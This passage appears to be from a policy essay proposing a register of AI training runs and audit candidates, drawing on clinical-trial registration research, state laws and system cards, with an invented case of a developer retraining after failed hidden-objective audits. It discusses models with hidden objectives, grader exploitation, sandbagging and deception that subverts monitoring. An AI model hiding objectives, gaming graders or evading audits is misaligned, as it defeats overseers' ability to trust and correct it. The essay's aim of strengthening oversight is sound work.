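The most useful evidence comes from economics. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, looked for signs of *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one reaches statistical significance. If many researchers do this, the published literature will have a suspicious surplus of results just past the threshold for significance. The data were 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals, covering 2018 to 2021 according to the working paper, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis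 Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

Registered studies showed significantly fewer signs of p-hacking than unregistered ones only when the researchers had also filed a complete analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues attribute this to the many registrations that had no such plan, or too little detail to restrict what the researchers did after they had the data.

Researchers weren't randomly assigned to write full plans, so part of the difference may exist because careful researchers are more likely to write them. Economists also face different pressures than drug companies do. But the finding fits what a designer would expect, and it is the best reason in this literature to insist on a precise training registration.

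Gopal and colleagues found that 89% of the unregistered trials reported favourable results, compared with 64% of the registered ones. This difference may not mean that registration restrains researchers, because it held regardless of when they had registered. If declaring a plan in advance were what restrained them, late registrants' results should look more like those of researchers who never registered. More scrupulous teams may simply be more likely to register at some point.

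Discrepancies don't appear to be getting rarer either. The 2023 review found no relationship between an article's publication year and the discrepancy rate it reported. It searched the literature only up to December 2019, so the rate may have fallen since, but Prieto and colleagues still put it at about one trial in three.

### Attempts to put discrepancies right

Many people have counted discrepancies, but only one of the 89 articles in the 2023 review reports an attempt to do anything about them. The researchers checked all 67 trials that five journals published over six weeks and sent the editors 58 letters, one for each trial with a discrepant outcome. This approach relies on volunteers, and it begins only after a paper is published, when doctors may already have read it.

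It would be better to catch discrepancies between a paper and its registration before publication. The review mentions a later trial in which researchers sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, but this had no detectable effect on discrepancies. Peer reviewers have many other things to assess and may not see checking a paper against a register as their job. A further study, so far only a feasibility test, gave one reviewer the specific task of checking for discrepancies.

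One null result doesn't prove that information alone never helps, but it would be unwise to attach a training registration to an audit report and hope that somebody compares the two. The audit contract could name someone to compare them and require that person to sign a list of differences, even if the list is empty. The comparison should happen before the developer announces the release, while a correction can still change what readers are told.

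### How far the comparison goes

Trials are easier to track than training runs in several ways. A trial needs participants, and even the modest California trials had a median of 50. It also normally needs approval from an ethics board, and often involves a hospital, a funder and a regulator, each with its own files. Researchers have used these files to find studies without relying on the register. Of the 89 articles in the 2023 review, seven found their studies through ethics boards, three through funders and two through regulators. A training branch needs no approval from outside the company, and one engineer can start it and delete it within a few days.

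Trials also move slowly enough for a one-year reporting deadline to make sense. A developer may release a model within days of its final audit and replace it a few months later, so results that arrive after a year would have little practical use. A training register should therefore require results before release. This makes enforcement simpler in one respect, because a reader can tell on the day of release whether an entry is incomplete, without waiting for late results.

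Outsiders can check compliance with trial registration because the registers are public. Chen, Gopal, Malički and their colleagues needed nobody's permission to compare registrations with papers, and the Oxford tracker also uses public data. If the entries in a training register are confidential, outsiders can't do this unpaid checking, and the few people with access have to do it all themselves. Publishing only the number of registered candidates and the number audited would still allow a little outside checking.

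Another difference is that a company may run dozens of trials over several years, while a post-training team can produce as many checkpoints in one run. If a register demanded as much paperwork for each checkpoint as for a trial, it would soon fill up with careless entries. Its designers would do better to ask for full details only on candidate checkpoints, and for one line on every other checkpoint that somebody tested.

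There are, however, very few frontier developers. The FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, many of whom may run one trial and never have to deal with the register again. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul commitment. An inspector could visit each of them every year, get to know the people who run the training clusters, and notice if the records were less detailed than the year before.

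Between 2017 and October 2023, the FDA carried out more than 430 inspections that included a check on registration and reporting. It found few violations, and sponsors quickly corrected most of them. Perhaps organisations that expect an inspection keep their entries in order. But the inspected sponsors may also have been unusually diligent, which would explain why inspectors found few violations even though the agency's later analysis found results missing for 29.6% of studies.

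Fewer than 5% of the FDA's preliminary notices came from inspections or complaints. The agency found most suspected violations by comparing the public register with its own data, which include confidential applications from companies that want to test or sell a product. An inspector of AI developers would have no comparable data unless the developers handed over job records and evaluation logs. There are few enough developers to visit them all, but the inspector would still need an independent list of what to look for.

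In the specialty journals, industry-funded trials and trials of FDA-regulated products were also registered late less often than other trials. A large AI developer resembles a drug company more than a university department with one trial and no administrator, so it should find the paperwork manageable, but it also has a drug company's reasons to hide a bad result. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell its product, so it has to stay on good terms with the agency that checks its entries. A purely voluntary training register would give nobody that kind of leverage over an AI developer.

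## Decide who holds the register and what makes developers use it

Journals and a regulator backed the clinical trial registers, but many sponsors still filed late or not at all. Nobody yet backs a register of AI training plans. The choice of who holds it affects which gaps are found, how much competitors learn, and what a developer loses by leaving out a run.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | Who sees the entries | Who can spot a late or missing one | What the holder can do about it |
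|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own staff, and outsiders if it publishes them | Staff who know what was trained | Correct the entry |
| The auditor | The auditor and its client | The auditor, using job and evaluation records, for that client only | Refuse to sign, or report the gap if the contract allows it |
| An independent body | The body's staff; the public sees what the rules release | The body, for late entries and repeated audits; it needs an auditor's help to find missing runs | Publish a list of overdue entries, or bar an auditor |
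| A regulator | Officials, and possibly anyone who files a records request | The regulator, if it demands the developer's records | Fine the developer, if the law allows it |

A register on the developer's own servers costs almost nothing and reveals nothing to outsiders. If an outside service timestamps each entry, the developer can't backdate one. But the developer can still leave out a training run, and only its employees would know.

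An auditor is more likely to discover that candidates were left off the register, but its contract may prevent it from telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The developer could also hire a different auditor next year, who would start without the earlier records. The contract should let the auditor publish the number of candidates registered, audited and unaccounted for, whatever the result, and require that any successor receive the register.

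An independent body would see filings from every developer and auditor, so it would notice if a developer took the same candidate from one auditor to another. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Such a body could hold the register, but someone would have to create it first. If AI companies ran the register themselves, they would have to keep each company's entries from the others' staff, because competition law may restrict what rivals tell each other privately.

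A regulator can compel a developer to answer, but the FDA's record shows that it may not use that power. A government register also needs money and protection from records requests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law also known as SB 315, charges large developers for the cost of running its scheme and exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law.

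For a scheme starting now, the auditor seems best placed to hold the full entries, while an outside body keeps the dates and counts. At first, that body could be little more than a timestamp service and a public web page. A regulator would need the power to demand training recipes when the counts are inconsistent, but it wouldn't need to read them every week.

### What a plan gives away

The main drawback of registering is the risk to secrecy. Haydn Belfield argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (January 2025) that the paperwork is a small burden, because a company about to start a frontier training run already has the information. He is more concerned about what competitors could learn.

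A rival could use the start and end dates of training to estimate when the model will come out, and hurry to release its own first. The amount of compute would suggest how good the model will be and what it cost. A description of the data might reveal a source nobody else knew about. But Belfield doubts companies would mind saying who will evaluate the model, since they publish this afterwards in system cards.

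For the dates, compute and data, he concludes only that companies must weigh the commercial cost against the public benefit. For security measures, he says the company could state publicly whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details to its home government. He also points out that compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability should be consistent with each other, so a government that sees all four can notice when one looks wrong.

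Belfield writes about a single large training run, and his list doesn't include the number of runs or candidates. A rival can roughly estimate the post-training budget from the number of candidates, and may guess that something has gone badly if it jumps from four to forty between models. The methods are more sensitive, and the amendments are the most sensitive. An amendment explaining that the model learned to exploit a grader, and how the developer repaired it, could save a competitor weeks of work. An auditor needs the same information to judge whether the repair removed the fault.

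A developer can seal an entry by publishing only a commitment to it. This hides the contents but not the date, and rivals who saw twelve new commitments in a week would infer that a release is near. The developer could instead publish one value every Monday that covers all the week's entries, or a random value if there are none. Sealing also prevents outsiders from judging the plan. A developer might commit only to submitting "the most promising" version, and readers wouldn't find out until it was too late to object. The auditor should therefore read each entry before the developer seals it.

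Delaying publication fully protects a release date, since the release itself makes the date public. It protects methods less well, because a year may be long enough to protect a fix to one faulty grader, but a general technique could still be valuable after that.

The developer could also publish only the counts, such as "four candidates registered, four audited, one failed". Readers would then learn about the failures without learning any trade secrets. A one-word label for each change ("seed", "data", "grader") would reveal very little and would help readers judge whether the developer had removed the cause of a failure.

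These methods work best in combination. The following schedule is one possibility:

| Part of the entry | What a competitor could learn | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed commitment | Very little, if the developer publishes on a fixed schedule | At filing |
| Names of auditors and the time they will have | Little about the model, though perhaps when it is due | At filing, or at release if the dates are sensitive |
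| Numbers of runs, candidates, audits and failures | The rough size of the effort, and whether it went badly | At release |
| Label for each change | The general kind of problem the developer had | At release |
| Data, settings and full amendments | The recipe | After a year or more, or never; the auditor sees them from the start |

### Whether candour pays

Even a register that leaked no methods would expose failures. Suppose two developers each audit four candidates, and each has three that fail. One developer reports all four results and the other reports only the pass. A customer who takes both reports at face value will prefer the second developer, although both had the same results.

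The size of this penalty depends on how readers interpret silence. In the earlier example of a method that is either good or useless, a trusting reader assumes that a silent developer passed on the first attempt and gives its model an 88% chance of being aligned. Admitting one failure would lower that to 61%, so no developer would volunteer a failure.

A warier reader assumes that the silent developer kept trying until something passed, which puts the chance at 49%. Developers with no failures or one failure (88% and 61%) now gain by proving it, and only those with two or more (24% at best) prefer to stay silent. But once the others have disclosed their results, silence implies at least two failures, and the estimate for a silent developer drops to about 4%. A developer with exactly two failures would then do better to admit them. The same reasoning applies to a developer with three, and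 so on, until nobody gains by staying silent. Economists call this *unravelling*. If it happened, a voluntary register would work without a legal requirement to use it.

Unravelling requires that readers know developers can hide candidates, and that developers can prove their counts. Neither condition holds at present. Readers of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had no count of Meta's private variants until outside researchers made one. And if nobody can check completeness, a developer with three failures can enter only one and claim the 61%. Candid developers are therefore most likely to be penalised when a voluntary register is new, which is when getting developers to join matters most.

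Customers and insurers might still reward developers for candour. An insurer that pays when a model causes harm has good reason to ask how many related models failed, and a government department buying a model for defence work could ask the same. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write auditing requirements into procurement and to insist that frontier developers carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the paper's listed authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so there is at least some interest in the insurance trade. But these recommendations don't show that buyers already ask about failed models, and the paper lists stronger incentives among auditing's most urgent needs.

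Competitors may have a better reason to want a register. A developer that wants to spend another month on a suspicious model can do so more comfortably if it knows that others aren't quietly discarding their failures. Belfield expects disclosure to encourage a race to the top, in which one company promises a more rigorous evaluation and others try to match it. In September 2026, six large companies signed a White House accord on safety controls, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so companies can't learn from it what others have discarded.

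A buyer or insurer could remove much of the penalty for candor by requiring the same counts from every developer. Competitors would then have to report too, and a candid developer's three failures out of four might look quite ordinary beside their numbers.

### What laws and promises now require

None of the instruments discussed here clearly requires a developer to declare its runs, its candidates or its failed audits, though some come closer than others.

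In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to share some information before training. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The developer has normally chosen its candidate by the time of such a review, so a reviewer who sees only that model is in the same position as the auditor who receives the tenth of ten models.

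The White House accord followed on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Because the external auditor assesses the controls and not each model, a developer whose monitoring correctly flagged nine bad candidates could receive an excellent report that mentions none of them.

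The accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its details are still being worked out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a December 3 White House announcement that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Those standards would be a convenient place to require a count of candidates and failed audits. The companies could also ask their board committees to review that count.

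Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. An evaluator could learn about discarded candidates by being there when the team discards them. But readers would benefit only if the evaluator could see the job and evaluation records and was free to publish the counts.

OpenAI also published a text in September 2026 on safety cases for training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Someone could write a persuasive safety case for the tenth candidate and leave out the other nine. A reviewer could prevent this by refusing to accept a clean audit as evidence unless the safety case states how many candidates there were.

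European rules do cover some information about training. Belfield wrote that annexes to the EU AI Act and a draft of its Code of Practice for general-purpose models required information similar to what he proposes. That information would describe a training run but might not list related runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company thinks its practices fit the Code and California's law. The risk processes it describes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally, so they would not cover a candidate rejected before any deployment. A European regulator might read the Code more broadly than OpenAI does.

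California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), all three require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials their risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. These shared duties don't include providing a list of runs or candidates. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so under the other two laws a developer doesn't have to commission an audit or disclose a failed one.

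The Illinois law comes closest to what a register needs. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. It must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

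But the audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, not whether each model has hidden objectives. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, and lending a model to someone whose main purpose is to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Ten candidates trained from one large base model would probably all count as frontier models, because the law adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original run, but only the released one would need a report.

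A failed audit would rarely count as a reportable incident either. The law requires a report within 72 hours if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and an auditor would usually find deception through such an evaluation.

The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Announcing a clean audit while concealing nine failures might break this rule. The argument is untested, and a developer could reply that choosing the best candidate is normal practice. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so customers and rivals couldn't bring the case.

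Illinois could still require registration without passing a new law. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must include basic details, such as owners and contact information, and all other information the state's emergency management agency requires. The agency could ask for the number of candidates and failed audits, though a developer might argue in court that the legislature meant only administrative details. The law doesn't list these statements among the records exempt from public requests, so developers would need another exemption to keep the numbers confidential.

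A developer could also bind itself by promising in its framework to register every candidate before the first audit. The Illinois General Assembly made large developers liable for breaking their own frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The yearly auditor would have to check whether the developer had kept its promise. The developer could later delete the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, so the published finding might hurt the company more than the fine.

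## Compare the register with the audit and report the result

After an audit, a reviewer has to compare what the developer registered with what it did, and tell readers how much to trust the result. The reviewer could work for the auditor or for the body that holds the register. They need the registration and its amendments, the dated commitments, the audit-tool log, and the developer's job and evaluation records. They also need the model file that the auditor examined and the one that the developer intends to release.

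### The review in six steps

1. The reviewer hashes both files and checks them against the commitment. If the two files differ, the audit describes a model that nobody will use, and the review should stop until the developer has explained why.
2. The reviewer checks that the file follows the registered rule for choosing candidates. If the rule names step 20,000 of run 3, the training transcript or job records should show that the file came from there.
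3. The reviewer counts the runs, branches, candidates and audits in the plan, then counts them again in the logs. Audits of different files and repeated audits of one file need separate totals.
4. The reviewer lists every difference, including those covered by an amendment, before judging any of them. A reviewer who judges while listing will be tempted to leave out whatever looks harmless.
5. For each difference, the reviewer establishes what caused it, when, and which audit results the developer had seen by then.
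6. The reviewer states what the result would have been worth if the developer had followed the plan, and what it is worth now.

The first four steps are mostly clerical, and software can do much of the work. The fifth takes judgement, so it helps to have a classification ready.

### What a deviation does to the evidence

It is best to sort deviations by their effect on the evidence, because a developer can seriously weaken an audit while acting responsibly. For example, a developer should repair a fault that an audit reveals, but the repaired model is a new candidate created because of an audit result, so a later clean audit is harder to interpret.

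| Deviation | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restart after a machine failure, from the same checkpoint with the same data and settings | Harmless | The run continues and there is no new candidate |
| Branch after a corrupted dataset, before any audit | Informative if disclosed | There is a new candidate, but no audit result influenced it |
| Candidate dropped before its audit because training became unstable | Informative if disclosed | Readers need to know that the developer hadn't already tested it for the trait |
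| Second audit of a candidate that failed, with no registered rule for combining the two | Damaging | A misaligned model gets another chance to pass |
| New candidate trained or chosen after a failed audit | Damaging | The developer selected it, or changed its training, in response to the result |

Disclosure matters even when the deviation is reasonable. In the earlier example, the developer's method is equally likely to be good or useless. Suppose the reviewer finds that the released model is a branch and that the developer abandoned its parent. If the developer can show that a disk corrupted the data before any audit, the clean audit still counts as a pass on the first attempt, and the model has an 88% chance of being aligned. If the developer abandoned the parent because it failed an audit, the chance is 61%. A reader who isn't told about the branch can't know which figure applies.

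An undisclosed branch also means that the register is incomplete, even if there was an innocent reason for the branch. The list of deviations should therefore show which ones the developer reported and which ones the reviewer discovered.

### If nobody can establish the cause

Developers will describe many branches as bug fixes, and many will be. Three questions help distinguish a real repair from another attempt to pass the audit. Did anyone record the fault before the audit result arrived? Did the developer apply the repair to every run that used the faulty code, or only to the one that failed? Could the fault plausibly have produced the trait the auditor found?

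If these checks don't show which explanation is right, the reviewer should mark the deviation as unresolved and assume the less favourable explanation when restating the result. Like the rule that an unexplained entry counts as a failed audit, this will sometimes be unfair to an honest developer with poor records. The reviewer can reduce this unfairness by also stating how much the result would show if the developer's explanation were true, and what evidence would confirm that explanation.

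### Two registered candidates and four audits

In an invented case, a developer registers two runs that differ only in their random seed. The candidates are the checkpoints at step 20,000, and each will have one audit for hidden objectives. On May 10, the auditor reports that both failed.

On May 12, the developer branches run 1 from an earlier checkpoint and logs the reason as "bug fix: data loader". The resulting model, candidate 3, fails its audit on May 20. The next day the developer branches run 2 and logs "bug fix: grader". This produces candidate 4, which gets a clean audit on May 30. The developer wants to release it.

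The developer committed to candidate 4 two days before its audit, and the audited and released files both match the committed hash. But candidate 4 breaks the registered rule, which allowed only checkpoints from the two original runs. The audit-tool log contains four audits of four different files, so the developer exceeded its limits on candidates and audits by two each. Each of the two main entries in the list of deviations covers one branch and the extra audit that followed it.

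The data-loader fault was real. An engineer reported on May 3, a week before the first audit result, that the loader was repeating some examples, and the developer has since fixed it in all its runs. But the developer was willing to submit candidates 1 and 2 with this fault, and trained a replacement only after both had failed. The deviation is therefore damaging, because the fault explains what changed in candidate 3 but not why the developer trained it. Repeated examples also seem unlikely to cause a hidden objective, so candidate 3's failure counts against the same method as the first two failures.

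The grader repair is harder to judge. The developer says the grader had been rewarding models for concealing their mistakes, which might well teach a model to hide an objective. But nobody recorded the fault until the day after candidate 3 failed, and the developer hasn't retrained run 1 with the repaired grader. The reviewer marks this deviation as unresolved.

The developer can show one clean audit of a committed model. Someone who assumed this was the first attempt would give candidate 4 an 88% chance of being aligned. Given the three failures before the pass, the chance is about 6%.

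Both figures rest on the assumptions of the earlier two-method example: the audit is right nine times in ten, its errors are independent, and all four candidates came from one method, which is equally likely to be good or useless. If the 10% method is added as a third possibility, a candidate that passes after three failures has a 31% chance of being aligned. If the reader already knew that one candidate in ten is aligned, as in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the chance would be 50% regardless of how many had failed.

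The assumption of a single method matters most here. If the grader repair created a new method, again equally likely to be good or useless, then candidate 4 passed on that method's first attempt and the figure returns to 88%. If the reviewer thought before the fourth audit that there was a 10% chance the repair had created a new method, candidate 4's chance of being aligned is about 33%, because the clean result is itself some evidence that the repair worked. If the reviewer had thought there was a 50% chance, the answer would be 73%.

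However, the developer designed the repair after reading three audit reports, so the repair may also have made misaligned models better at passing. If those models now pass half the time instead of one time in ten, even a completely new method gives only 60%.

Suppose the auditor discovers that candidate 2 failed because of a fault in the audit tool. Excluding that result leaves two failures before the pass, and the original single-method assumptions then give candidate 4 a 24% chance of being aligned. The auditor can do better by repairing the tool and auditing candidate 2 again. If candidate 2 passes, candidate 4's chance rises to 72%, because two of the method's four models have now passed, and if it fails, the chance returns to 6%.

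The auditor should also check whether the same fault affected the other three audits, including the clean one. The developer has far more reason to look for faults behind a failure than behind a pass. Checking only the failures would remove some false alarms from the record but leave every mistaken pass in it.

The developer still has a way to rescue the result. It can register two more candidates with the repaired grader and new seeds, and have each one audited once. If both pass, candidate 4 has an 81% chance of being aligned, even if the repair changed nothing and all six models came from one method. One extra pass gives only 35%. (Both figures assume that the audit has no blind spot for this training recipe.)

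### A sample audit statement

The reviewer shouldn't publish these percentages, since they depend on error rates that nobody has measured and a starting estimate that readers may not share. The statement should give the counts and explain how they affect the conclusion:

> The auditor examined candidate 4 and found no sign of a hidden objective. The hash of the examined file matches the developer's commitment of May 28 and the file intended for release. The developer registered two candidates and two audits, but the audit-tool log lists four of each. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 failed. The developer disclosed that candidates 3 and 4 were unregistered, and trained each of them after seeing failed audits. Candidate 3 included a repair to a data loader, and records from before the first audit confirm the fault. Candidate 4 included a repair to a grader, but the earliest record of that fault dates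 from the day after the third failure. The reviewer could not verify that the grader repair removed the cause of the failures, that the reinforcement learning followed the declared procedure, or that the developer tested no other models with its own tools. This result is much weaker than a clean audit of a single registered candidate. If the grader repair did not remove the cause, the clean audit is more likely to be a mistake than a sign that the model is safe. Clean audits of two further registered candidates, trained with the repaired grader, would strengthen the result considerably.

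The statement contains almost nothing about the developer's methods apart from the two faults. If those are sensitive, they could be described only as "data" and "grader", with the details left to the full report. The paragraph on what the reviewer could not verify should stay even when there are no deviations, because nobody can yet verify reinforcement learning or rule out in-house tests.

### What system cards disclose about snapshots

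Recent system cards contain parts of such a statement. The results in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. Anthropic also writes that it generally evaluates several snapshots during training and judges dangerous capabilities from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

The exceptions matter for interpretability audits. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The investigator found, for example, that the model sometimes represented made-up facts internally as fabrications. But the activity came from an earlier snapshot, not the released model. Anthropic states in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that all the activity in the corresponding analysis came from an early snapshot. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing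 this, but a reviewer would still have to record a mismatch at the first step.

The clearest counts come from Anthropic's checks for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The model's card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one. For Opus 5, Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from the final model and 150 from a near-final snapshot that it says behaved much like the final one. These numbers show which snapshots contributed to one check, but not how many candidates the company tested for misalignment or what it did with the results.

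Outside evaluators often test a model before it is finished. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, writes in the Opus 5 card that it tested "a pre-release checkpoint". It reran its evaluations on the release versions of older models for comparison. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Its statement in Anthropic's card identifies the model only by name.

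OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested a "near-final, representative version" over three days. Apollo cautions that the low rates of misbehaviour it found are not substantial evidence either way, because the model often voiced suspicions that it was being tested and the time was short. The card's summary of the UK institute's tests doesn't name a checkpoint.

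A reader can't match the phrase "near-final" to a hash, though it may be accurate in all these cases. The last few days of training may also include a fix for whatever the evaluators found. Evaluators who have to report before release can't reasonably wait for the released file, but the developer could publish the hash of the version each evaluator received, and the evaluator could repeat a small part of its tests on the released model.

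Anthropic has also tried something close to a reviewer's comparison. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussion channels and had the model check a near-final draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment for misrepresentations and important omissions. The model judged the draft honest but flagged two main shortfalls in coverage and "inconsistent references to model snapshots", and Anthropic revised the text. This kind of check can catch an omission that staff have discussed, but it is a weak substitute for an outside reviewer because the developer supplied the model, the instructions and the records.

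The Astra card also has a dated change log. On September 9, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, and on September 22 it corrected some health scores because of a misconfigured evaluation. A developer could report late discoveries about its candidates in the same way. OpenAI also describes a new alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. With a register, the developer would count every candidate that failed it.

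Developers could improve their cards with almost no effort by numbering the snapshots and using those numbers throughout instead of "early" and "near-final". They could also add a line stating how many snapshots anyone had scored for misalignment, how many had shown a problem, and how often the developer had changed the training as a result.
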